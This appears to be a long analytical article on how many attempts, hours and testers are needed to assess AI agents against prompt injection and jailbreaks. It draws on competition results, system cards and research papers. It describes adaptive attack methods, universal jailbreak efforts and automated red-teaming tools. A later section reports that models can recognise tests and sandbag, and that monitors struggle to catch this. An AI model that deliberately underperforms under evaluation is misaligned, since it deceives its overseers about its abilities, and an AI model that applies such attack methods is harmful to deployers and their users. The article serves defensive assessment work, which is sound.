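Developers sometimes publish success rates for both one attempt and many, so readers can check the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's November 2025 results for that model. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for an agent that operates a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Schneier on Security.

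| Model and date of results | One attempt | More attempts | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

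The formula's prediction is too high every time, and for Opus 4.5 the gap grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because an average rate hides large differences between scenarios. Suppose five of A's ten paths have a success rate of 10 per cent and the other five have a rate of zero. The average is 5 per cent, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts on a path will almost certainly produce a success. In fact this is true of only five paths, because the other five will never produce a success, however many attempts are made.

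The 2026 competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every scenario had received the same number of attempts and had the same 0.5 per cent success rate, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Participants' uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

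The formula works better when nearly every scenario is weak. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks from these and ran them against 19 models. With one query, the attacks produced 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100 per cent for most models. The paper found that 10 to 100 queries were enough for nearly all behaviours on most agents.

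If a single attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the formula predicts 89 per cent success after ten attempts, which fits those results fairly well. But the results came from proven attacks on models from 2025 or earlier. A tester will find a fault in an agent that weak within the first hour, so the formula is hardly needed.

A success rate also depends on the set of attacks. In the Gray Swan test that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6 per cent of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5. In a different evaluation in the same July 2026 system card, Anthropic reports success rates of 29.7 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.93 per cent for Sonnet 5, both with extended thinking and without safeguards. Mythos 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 5 only in the first test. A company therefore can't assume that *p* from a system card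 applies to its own refund agent.

### Attackers who learn

The formula also assumes that the tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. But a competent tester reads the agent's refusal, works out what gave the attack away and rewrites the attack. A tester who uses this method, called an adaptive attack, may need far fewer than 598 attempts.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues on 12 defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but once attackers adapted, the rates were above 90 per cent for most of them. *AUTOPI* also cites a study in which attackers who could see inside the model had success rates above 50 per cent against all eight agent defences they tried.

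If a tester runs 598 stock attacks against such a defence and all of them fail, the rule of three correctly gives an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on the success rate of stock attacks. An adaptive attacker might still succeed nine times out of ten. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis quote, warns that "fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

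Damianakis and Psounis built an adaptive attacker and tested it on AgentDojo's scenarios. In one version, a language model starts with a standard attack and keeps rewriting it, using notes on why earlier attempts failed. Against the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B, the standard attack alone succeeded in 10.4 per cent of scenarios, while the adaptive attacker succeeded in 68.2 per cent with up to 601 attempts per scenario.

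The same method achieved much less against Claude Haiku 5.5, also in 2026. The standard attack succeeded in four of 97 scenarios, and hundreds of further attempts on each of the others succeeded in only two more. A tester who stopped after one attempt per scenario would have missed most of the scenarios in which the method could defeat Qwen, but only a third of those in which it could defeat Haiku. The other 91 scenarios aren't necessarily safe, because a skilled person might invent strategies that the attacker didn't have.

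The quality of the attacks can matter more than their number. Another attacker in the study, Climbing the Hill, had trained on other models before the test. Its first attempt succeeded in 42.6 per cent of the Qwen scenarios. The version of AUTOPI that works through a catalogue of techniques needed up to 529 attempts per scenario to reach 42.9 per cent. The buyer of an assessment therefore needs to know what the testers tried and whether they changed it in response to failures, as well as how many attempts they made.

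Testers can also adapt too narrowly. With 529 attempts per scenario, the rewriting version succeeded in 67.0 per cent of the Qwen scenarios and the catalogue version in 42.9 per cent. But the rewriting version's successes used only 20 of the 34 techniques in the catalogue, while the catalogue version's used 31. Rewriting one promising attack is better for showing that an agent can be hijacked, and trying many techniques is better for finding out what to repair.

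Damianakis and Psounis report that in Google DeepMind's 2026 tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, an adaptive attacker that was free to choose its technique succeeded in 40 per cent of scenarios within 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to text that imitates new turns in the conversation, it succeeded in 64 per cent. These results suggest that free choice can lead an attacker away from the best technique. A tester should probably set aside some attempts for each major technique, even if another one looks more promising at first.

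### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

An agent that handles 90,000 emails a year will meet many more texts than any tester can send it in two weeks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what happens at that scale from a much smaller test. They let each query have its own success probability, so the chance of at least one success becomes

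1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

One strong attack can matter more than many weak ones. If attacks succeed independently of each other, a hundred attacks that each work 0.1 per cent of the time have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success. Adding one attack that works 20 per cent of the time raises that chance to about 28 per cent.

The method has four steps:

1. Measure how often each query produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording one success or failure.
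2. Take the ten queries with the highest rates.
3. Fit a line that relates those rates, on a suitable logarithmic scale, to the number of queries it takes to find one that strong.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest rate by the same proportion. Suppose the best of 100 attacks works 0.1 per cent of the time and the best of 1,000 works 1 per cent, so that the logarithm shrinks by a third. The method then predicts a rate of about 4.6 per cent for the best of 10,000 and about 13 per cent for the best of 100,000. Testing only the first 100 would have given little sign that such an attack existed.

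Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, a hundred times as many, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is still a wide margin, since with a forecast of 1 per cent the true risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Across their wider set of tests on the single most effective query, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

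The experiments were also quite unlike agent deployments. The models date from 2024, the queries asked for instructions for making dangerous substances, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. The line depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can change its slope. Most of the experiments relied on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, which a company that rents its model often can't see. The alternative, running each query many times, is expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query, and uses the estimates to calculate the chance that at least one of *n* unseen queries exceeds a chosen level of risk.

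For a two-week assessment, the first step is probably the most useful. A tester can pick the attacks that came closest to working and run each of them 50 times. If an attack succeeds in just one of those runs, the tester has found a weakness that a single attempt would almost certainly have missed.

### When paths can share attempts

The total of 143,520 attempts for B assumes that testers can learn nothing about one path from results on the other 239. That is too pessimistic if B's agents all use the same model, because an attack that works in an email may also work in a calendar invitation. At the opposite extreme, full pooling assumes that every path has the same success rate. Under that assumption, 598 attempts are enough for the whole deployment, whether A or B.

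| Attempts at a rate of 0.5% | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 5,980 | 143,520 |
| Full pooling | 598 | 598 |
| Attempts per path under full pooling | about 60 | 2 or 3 |

Good evidence supports some pooling. The holodeck template worked in about half of the 2026 competition's scenarios with small changes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one version is worth trying on the next.

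Attacks that work on one developer's model can also work on another's, depending on which model they first worked on. The attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models in the 2026 competition. None of the attacks selected from those that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus 4.5. A tester reusing old attacks should therefore start with those that worked on the most resistant models, because the failure of attacks taken from weak models is poor evidence that a strong model is safe.

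Full pooling goes too far, because the same model can behave very differently from one task to another. In the February 2026 results for Opus 4.6, the attack on the graphical interface had a 78.6 per cent chance of success within 200 attempts without safeguards, and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports no success in 200 attempts. Pooling the two settings would give an average that describes neither.

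Controls around the model also affect how often attacks succeed. Damianakis and Psounis replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3.6-35B in 351 scenarios, unchanged, with each of three protective systems around the model. Between 2.6 and 8.3 per cent worked again, depending on the system. The attacker couldn't adapt, so the true rates are probably higher. If only some of B's paths have such protection, results from the protected paths are a poor guide to the unprotected ones, and vice versa.

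Pooling can also hide one bad path. Suppose B's refund tool can be hijacked through web chat in 10 per cent of attempts and every other path is safe. That path raises the average over all 240 paths by only 0.04 percentage points. With two or three attempts on each path, the testers would miss it more than 70 per cent of the time, and they might truthfully report an average rate below 0.5 per cent.

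A sensible middle course is to pool paths that share a model, a kind of source and the same controls, but to separately test the paths that could do the most harm. Each group needs 598 attempts, so B's testers would need 3,588 if they made one group for each of the six untrusted sources. Testing the path from web chat to refunds separately would add 598.

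## What more testing time finds

If B's testers make all those attempts and 40 succeed, the company may have 40 faults to repair, or one fault that the testers exploited 40 times. This affects whether a second week of testing is worth the money, because rewording one successful attack adds successes but gives the company nothing else to fix.

### Forty successes or forty faults

The size of a test collection can give a false impression of variety, as can the steady rise in successes in the 2026 competition. *Who Tests the Testers?* explains that the 176 test cases in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, come from 44 scenarios, each worded four ways, so an agent that fails all four versions of one scenario probably has one fault.

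Two attacks can be counted as one kind of fault if a single repair would stop both. For example, an email and a web chat message might each get a refund because the refund tool never checks the order number. Adding that check would stop both attacks. If the web chat attack works for some other reason, the company needs two repairs.

Testers can also aim for variety from the start. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that first lists specific harms an agent could do with its tools, such as leaking a password or a social security number. It then writes several tests for each harm, and each new test must use a different sequence of tools or a different source of danger. For example, a user might ask the agent to email a social security number to a friend, or an incoming email might ask for it. The program rewrites the tests to make them more persuasive only after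 it has written this varied set.

Compared with simpler methods, the first stage roughly doubled the variety of tool sequences and multiplied the variety of harms by about 2.5. The rewriting stage raises the success rate. Zhou and colleagues are right to measure this separately from variety, because a tester can double the success rate without finding any new harms.

### What a benchmark leaves uncovered

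The most detailed evidence on agents comes from SafeAudit, the system introduced in *Who Tests the Testers?*. It generates new tests for an agent and checks how many of the resulting failures a developer could have prevented by learning from an existing benchmark. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists workflows, which are sequences of tool calls that a real user might set off. For each workflow, it picks a step that could go wrong.
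2. The model turns each workflow into concrete tests, with a named user, a plausible request and made-up data.
3. For every case in the existing benchmark, a language model writes a rule, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that prevents the failure when someone adds it to the agent's instructions.
4. A program selects a small set of rules that together prevent all the benchmark's failures, and a person removes duplicates. This left between 7 and 20 rules for each environment.
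5. The agent attempts the new tests with the rules added in turn. A test drops out as soon as the agent passes it, and any test still failing after the last rule counts as uncovered.

In one example, a user asks the agent to forward the third-quarter accounts to the billing head. The agent searches the contacts and finds two people, the company's own billing head and an outside contractor with a similar title. If it takes the first result without asking, it may send confidential accounts to the contractor, even though nobody has attacked it. Many of SafeAudit's tests involve ordinary or vague requests like this one, so they reveal careless behaviour as well as weakness against deception.

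The experiments covered 12 simulated environments, such as email, health and online shopping, from three benchmarks. SafeAudit generated 500 tests for each environment and ran them on three inexpensive models from 2024. The headline result is that the benchmarks missed more than 20 per cent of unsafe behaviour. But the figure ranged from 5.6 to 78 per cent across the 36 combinations of model and environment, and was below 20 per cent in 17 of them.

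The percentage is the share of generated tests that the agent still failed, not the share of all dangers that the benchmarks miss. The generator had instructions to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, so the tests were difficult by design. A language model judged whether each outcome was safe, and when the researchers replaced that judge with another, the uncovered rate for GPT-4o-mini in the email environment fell from 56.4 to 45.8 per cent.

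Newer models did much better. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had uncovered rates of 6.6 to 13.4 per cent across five environments, including 9.8 per cent in the email environment. The headline rate of over 20 per cent is therefore a poor guide to an agent built on a strong current model, although even 6.6 per cent would mean 33 failures in 500 tests.

A low rate can also result from a model's limited ability. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the three older models, may have done less harm partly because it got less done. It had the lowest average rate, 19 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Without any added rules, it also completed only 56 to 72 per cent of ordinary tasks, while GPT-4o-mini completed 84 to 92 per cent.

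The choice of tests made a large difference even when their number stayed the same. For GPT-4o-mini, 31.8 per cent of tests remained uncovered when a model listed ways the email agent might fail, compared with 56.4 per cent when SafeAudit worked through the workflows. SafeAudit had the highest share of uncovered tests in 31 of the 36 comparisons, and an adapted version of SIRAJ did in the other five.

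### A curve that flattens

The SafeAudit researchers generated 1,000 tests in each of two environments to see what a larger budget adds. They calculated the uncovered rate for the first 10 tests, the first 20, and so on up to 100. The rate rose at first and then levelled off, at a different value in each environment. They interpret this to mean that a larger budget reveals more kinds of unsafe behaviour, but that each increase adds less.

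That interpretation may be right, but the curve is weak evidence for it because it shows a percentage, not a running total. If the rate settles at 50 per cent, every ten further tests still produce about five uncovered failures, so the levelling off doesn't show that new faults were running out. The early rise probably means that the generator's first tests were closer to the benchmark than its later ones.

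A separate analysis gets closer to counting kinds. It labels each failure in three ways:

- how the error arose, for example because the agent guessed between two possible answers or relied on outdated information
- the stage at which it arose, such as looking something up or checking the result
- the detail that separated the right action from the wrong one, such as a person's role

A failure counts as new if the benchmark has nothing with the same combination. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered failures were new. In one new failure, the agent replied to the correct email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email. A language model decided whether two details were the same, so the exact share depends on its judgement.

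Testers can get a more useful curve from their own records by plotting the number of different repairs needed against tester-days. If successes keep rising in a straight line while the number of repairs levels off, the testers are mostly exploiting what they already know. Even then, a new tester or method may make the number of repairs rise again.

### Ten minutes or thousands of hours

The best records of human testing time come from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of such requests. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, not an outsider as in indirect prompt injection.

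The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government organisation that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long its experts took to jailbreak two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For the first model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that produced answers about biological misuse. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. By the time of the report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

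But the 40-fold increase applies to one well-defended subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a UK AISI speaker says the team took about five hours to jailbreak a single model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. UK AISI attributes such gaps mostly to how much effort developers put into particular defences. A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant. In data from the 2025 Gray Swan competition on agents, scores on a general benchmark accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

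More recent tests have not taken much longer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the system card for the later GPT-5.6 reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours.

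Other defences have withstood far longer testing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In a bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions in detail, and nobody found one. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions.

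In February 2025, Anthropic put a model with safeguards online for a week and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. For the first five days, nobody succeeded on all eight. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Testers who stopped after five days would have reported that the safeguards had held.

Those late successes may have had causes other than extra time. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted better attackers or made existing ones try harder. Participants also had two advantages that real attackers probably wouldn't have. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

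Even the effort it took to find one universal jailbreak is uncertain, because it depends on whose time you count. Anthropic estimates that the 339 people who answered at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration. All 13,960 visitors together spent more than 10,000 hours.

Chance could easily explain why testers found no universal jailbreak in the bounty programme and one in the demonstration. If testers find one every 3,700 hours on average, and every hour is equally likely to produce one, they will find none in 44 per cent of 3,000-hour tests.

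Under the same assumption, the rule of three applies to hours. After 3,000 hours without a success, the 95 per cent upper bound is one success per 1,000 hours. Ten tester-days are about 80 hours, so if the testers have no success in that time, the bound is one per 27 hours. An assessment of that length would probably find a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours, but it would have only about a 2 per cent chance of finding one that takes 3,700 hours.

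Anthropic continued to test newer versions. In a later bounty round with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a redesigned system. No attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would, but some attacks may have got it to answer some of them.

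Most of this evidence concerns chat models, so B's owner can't use the hours as an estimate for B. Someone who wants a fraudulent refund only needs to hijack one tool once, which should usually take less time than finding a universal jailbreak. But an attacker who sends a hostile email may never see how the agent reacted, which makes it harder to adjust the next attempt than in a chat, where the attacker can read each refusal. The very wide spread in times probably does apply to agents, because it depends so much on how well the developer has defended the particular thing the attacker wants.

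Some of the testers' time may be better spent preparing the agent than running attempts. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions of an agent that attempts hacking tasks, and the agent's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best version succeeded at a quarter of the tasks with about 13 per cent of the text-processing budget that an unimproved version needed to do the same.

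### Thirty reviewers and seven flaws

In a jailbreak test, nobody knows how many weaknesses exist. Research on ordinary software can avoid this problem by using a program with known flaws. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review by hand the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection. None of them found all seven.

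More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A long list of findings is therefore poor evidence that the assessor was careful, and someone has to check each item.

The formula for repeated attempts also shows how many reviewers a flaw may need. If each reviewer has a one in three chance of noticing it, and they work independently, eight reviewers have a 95 per cent chance of finding it between them. If each has a one in ten chance, it takes 29. A second reviewer helps a lot with moderately visible flaws but much less with obscure ones.

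Reviewers also do better when they know what to look for. In an online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, found a missing check on a program's input much more easily when the code suggested a familiar attack. Participants did better after the researchers told them about the problem and had them review the code again, but many still missed the flaw when no familiar attack was visible.

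These results probably apply quite well to the part of an agent assessment in which people read code, permissions and settings. B's reviewers might overlook a shared calendar as a route for hostile text because they have never seen an attack arrive that way. The results are less useful for predicting how many attacks it takes to make an agent misbehave, because an agent can react differently each time it reads the same email, whereas the seven flaws stayed in the same place for every reviewer.

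### Estimating the faults nobody found

B's assessors won't have a list of known flaws, but they can still estimate how many they missed by comparing what two testers found. This method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, then count how many of them appear in a second catch.

Suppose one tester finds 12 faults and another finds 10, working separately on the same part of the deployment. Four faults appear on both lists. The second tester found 4 of the first tester's 12, or a third. If the second tester found a third of all faults, then those 10 faults imply a total of 30. In general, the estimate is

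total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers that the two testers found and *m* is the number in common. Together they found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different faults, which leaves about 12 unseen.

The answer depends heavily on the overlap:

| Faults in common | Different faults found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
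| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

With numbers this small, the estimate can change a lot depending on whether two findings are counted as the same fault. If the testers found no faults in common, the formula gives no estimate.

Testers who think alike also distort the result. If both learned the job at the same firm and work from the same checklist, they will find and miss many of the same faults. The large overlap makes the deployment look almost fully explored. Two testing programs that use the same language model may have this problem too. If the testers instead divide the work, with one taking email and the other web chat, they will have few findings in common, and the estimate will be too high.

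If some faults are harder to find than others, the estimate can be too low even when the testers are independent. Suppose a deployment has 10 easy faults, which each tester finds 80 per cent of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 5 per cent of the time. On average, each tester finds 10 faults, and about 6.5 of these are found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 15 instead of 50. The testers would think they had missed one or two faults when they had missed more than 36.

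The Good–Turing estimate needs only one list. It answers a different question, namely how likely the next success is to reveal a kind of fault that the testers haven't seen. The estimate is

chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *N*

where *N* is the number of successes so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once.

Suppose B's 40 successes fall into 15 kinds, six of which occurred only once. The estimate is 6/40, or 15 per cent. This is reasonable because each of those six successes would have looked new if it had come last, as none of the other 39 is of the same kind.

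A figure of 15 per cent could represent a handful of fairly rare kinds of fault or thousands of very rare ones, so it doesn't show how many kinds remain. Neither method measures how serious the unseen faults are. Twelve unseen faults that each misspell a customer's name are less serious than a single unseen route to the payment system.

The way testers work can also change the Good–Turing estimate, even if the deployment stays the same. If one tester repeats a successful attack 60 more times, B will have 100 successes but still six kinds seen once, and the estimate will fall from 15 to 6 per cent. If the testers instead stop using each attack as soon as it works, nearly every kind will appear once, and the estimate will approach 100 per cent.

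When testers share habits, they keep succeeding in the same few ways, so there seems to be little left to find. If only a specialist in payment software could find a certain fault, a team without one will almost never find it, and the estimate of what remains will leave it out. At best, Good–Turing predicts what the same team would find next if it carried on in the same way, and an outside attacker may work quite differently.

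Despite these problems, the estimates can be a useful warning. If two testers test the same things and share hardly any findings, or if most kinds of fault have turned up only once, the assessment has probably stopped early. The opposite result is much weaker evidence that the work is complete.

### Errors that extra days don't cure

More time helps testers search a system more thoroughly, but the system they test may differ from the one customers will use. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI's simulated networks lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. An attack that works there might fail against a well-defended company.

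A simplified environment can also hide faults. Some of the environments in the SafeAudit experiments replayed recorded tool results regardless of what the agent had done before. *Who Tests the Testers?* suggests that this limited how many different failures the tests could reveal. If B's test copy contains only one client firm, the testers could attack it for a year without seeing one firm's records leak to another.

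Missing access causes a similar problem. After UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the fix (*GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*). More days of testing wouldn't have helped until someone corrected the configuration. B's testers would have the same problem if they couldn't see which records the agents had changed.

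If the testers all have the same habits, another week from them will probably add less than a week from someone with a different background. A web security specialist may concentrate on logins and database commands, while someone who has worked in customer service might know which sad stories persuade staff to break the refund policy. The second person may find faults the first wouldn't think to look for.

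A harder problem is that the model may recognise a test. UK AISI cites research showing that models can sometimes tell testing from real use. Its own experiments confirmed that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in subtle ways when told to. In tests of models released up to October 2025, UK AISI had not seen any model do this without instructions.

Deliberate failure is difficult to detect, particularly in agents. UK AISI tried programs that read a model's answers and reasoning, and probes that look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Both became less accurate when a larger model performed a complex task with tools. One possible reason is that the programs could not easily distinguish deliberate failure from a genuine mistake.

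Signs that a test is artificial can affect an assessment even if the agent isn't scheming. The agent may behave more cautiously when the inbox contains three messages and all the customers have names like "Test User". The error could also go the other way, because an agent may take risks it would otherwise avoid if nothing seems real. If an agent ignores 200 hostile emails because they look like part of a test, it will ignore another 200 in the same style for the same reason.

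## What automated testing shortens

A program can send deployment B's agents thousands of hostile messages overnight, which no team could do by hand in two weeks. But attacking is only one stage of an assessment. Automation barely affects some of the others, and it adds work that a manual test doesn't need.

### Seven stages

| Stage | What programs and AI agents speed up | What still takes people's time |
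|---|---|---|
| Access | Almost nothing | Agreeing the scope, creating accounts, getting suppliers' permission |
| Mapping | Reading code and settings, listing tools, tracing paths | Correcting the map where the documentation is wrong |
| Building the test environment | Inventing customers, restoring data between attempts | Making the copy realistic and sealing it off |
| Attack | Writing, sending and rewriting attacks | Choosing which harms to look for |
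| Judging results | Comparing records before and after each attempt | Deciding whether an unusual action did harm |
| Reproduction | Repeating an attack many times | Finding the cause |
| Reporting | Drafting descriptions, grouping duplicates | Ranking faults and agreeing on repairs |

If a ten-day assessment spends four days on attacks, it will still last six days even if the attacks take no time at all.

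Testers of ordinary software already use AI much more in some stages than in others. The vendor Pentest-Tools.com surveyed 158 practitioners for *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026) and found that 74 per cent used AI to scan for weaknesses and 69 per cent to write reports. Only 37 per cent used it to exploit weaknesses and 35 per cent to check repairs. All 158 already worked with AI tools, so the shares among testers in general are probably lower. The vendor attributes the differences between stages to testers using AI where mistakes are easy to catch. A wrong command on a live payment system could do much more harm than a wrong sentence in a draft report, which takes a few minutes to fix.

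Automation may save more calendar time than working time. *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, says a manual test takes six to ten days, plus time for the report, after a wait of up to six weeks for a tester. The writer has compared AI tools with human testers and considers the tools much faster and at least as accurate. A company with its own tool could skip the wait, but it would still have to give the tool a target and working credentials. For B, that means accounts on a system that 30 client firms share.

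### Three hours with Llama Scout

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) claims that an AI agent can shorten red teaming from weeks to hours. All three authors work for Dreadnode, which sells such tools. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt, such as translating it or wrapping it in a role-play. The agent then runs the attacks, scores the replies and drafts the findings.

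In the case study, one operator, who wrote no code, used the agent to attack Llama Scout, a model Meta released in 2025. The 68 goals included getting the model to write ransomware, a phishing email and a job advertisement with gendered language. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours. It could rewrite the prompt and try again when an attempt failed, so the attacks comprised 7,727 attempts. The reported success rate was 85 per cent.

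That rate is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. It is based on 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks (59.5 per cent) produced a full jailbreak. Another 20 produced partial compliance, and the model refused the remaining 253. At least 152 of the findings must therefore come from attacks that the study classes as refusals. The study also rates 152 findings as low severity, and these are probably the same ones. A buyer who read only the headline would think the attacks succeeded far more often than they did.

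The three hours also exclude most of the work that makes a deployment slow to assess. Scout is an older, mid-size model, and the operator tested it without tools, customer data or tenants. Nobody had to trace permissions or build a copy of a payment system, and each attempt produced only a piece of text to judge.

At the study's pace of roughly 2,600 attempts an hour, the 143,520 attempts in the simplest plan for B would take about 56 hours. The real pace would be much slower, because one of B's agents might make six tool calls before it reaches the hostile text, and a program then has to restore every record the agent changed.

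Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment with all their attack methods would take longer, and they estimate from their own work for the company that it would take days instead of weeks. They didn't time anyone doing the same job by hand or compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The study is good evidence that a program can run and document many attacks in an afternoon, but weak evidence of how much time that saves on a deployment like B.

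### A hundred runs against one target

An automated tester may also produce a different result each time it runs. To measure this, Erdem (2026) had four language models attack the same computer 100 times each in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* The computer had three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop open to SQL injection, a login with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone in. The instructions named the tools to use and listed the phases of the attack. Each run could take up to 25 steps.

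| Model | Runs that exploited all three weaknesses | Main reason for falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 of 100 | Stopped during early exploration |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 100 | The provider's service was overloaded |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 of 100 | Ran out of steps |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 of 100 | Declared the job finished too soon |

GPT-4o-mini went through the phases of the attack in 98 different orders in its 100 runs. There were only three weaknesses to exploit, so these weren't 98 different exploits, but the variation shows that one run is a poor guide to the next. In 38 runs it exploited two of the three. An owner who had paid for one of those runs would have received a report that listed two real weaknesses and gave no sign of the third.

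If each run has a 56 per cent chance of exploiting every vulnerability, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one of three independent runs will do so. But on a real system the tester has no full list of vulnerabilities to check against, so they can't tell which run was complete and have to merge the findings from all three.

Even a successful run can understate the damage an attacker could do. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the best record in the table, but it read the passwords stored on the file server in only two runs, compared with 52 for GPT-4o-mini. A report from Gemini would usually have mentioned an open file server but not what an attacker could take from it.

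These tests used small or older models and an easy target, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Results also vary between runs with stronger models and harder targets. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) gave AI penetration testers three applications with 108 known flaws. None of the several combinations of tool and model they tried, including some with GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found every flaw in a single run. Most of the team works for Ethiack, a security vendor.

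Merging three runs of the tool Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled the share of known flaws it found, and most of its reports remained correct. Another tool, PentAGI, used the same model but accumulated false reports across runs, making its merged list less precise than a typical single run. Repeating a run takes little effort, so it is worthwhile for a tool like Strix, but for a tool like PentAGI it mainly gives the person who checks the findings more to read.

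### Programs against professionals

The most realistic comparison of human and AI testers took place on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ten professionals about ten hours each to test the network. They counted only the first ten hours of testing by their own system, ARTEMIS, which directs several AI agents at once. The researchers scored each real flaw by severity and technical difficulty.

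One version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 flaws it reported were real. It cost $59 an hour, about the same as the study's $60 figure for a professional. The study also highlights a version that cost $18 an hour. That version beat five professionals, but only six of its 11 reports were correct. Eight of the professionals reported no false flaws.

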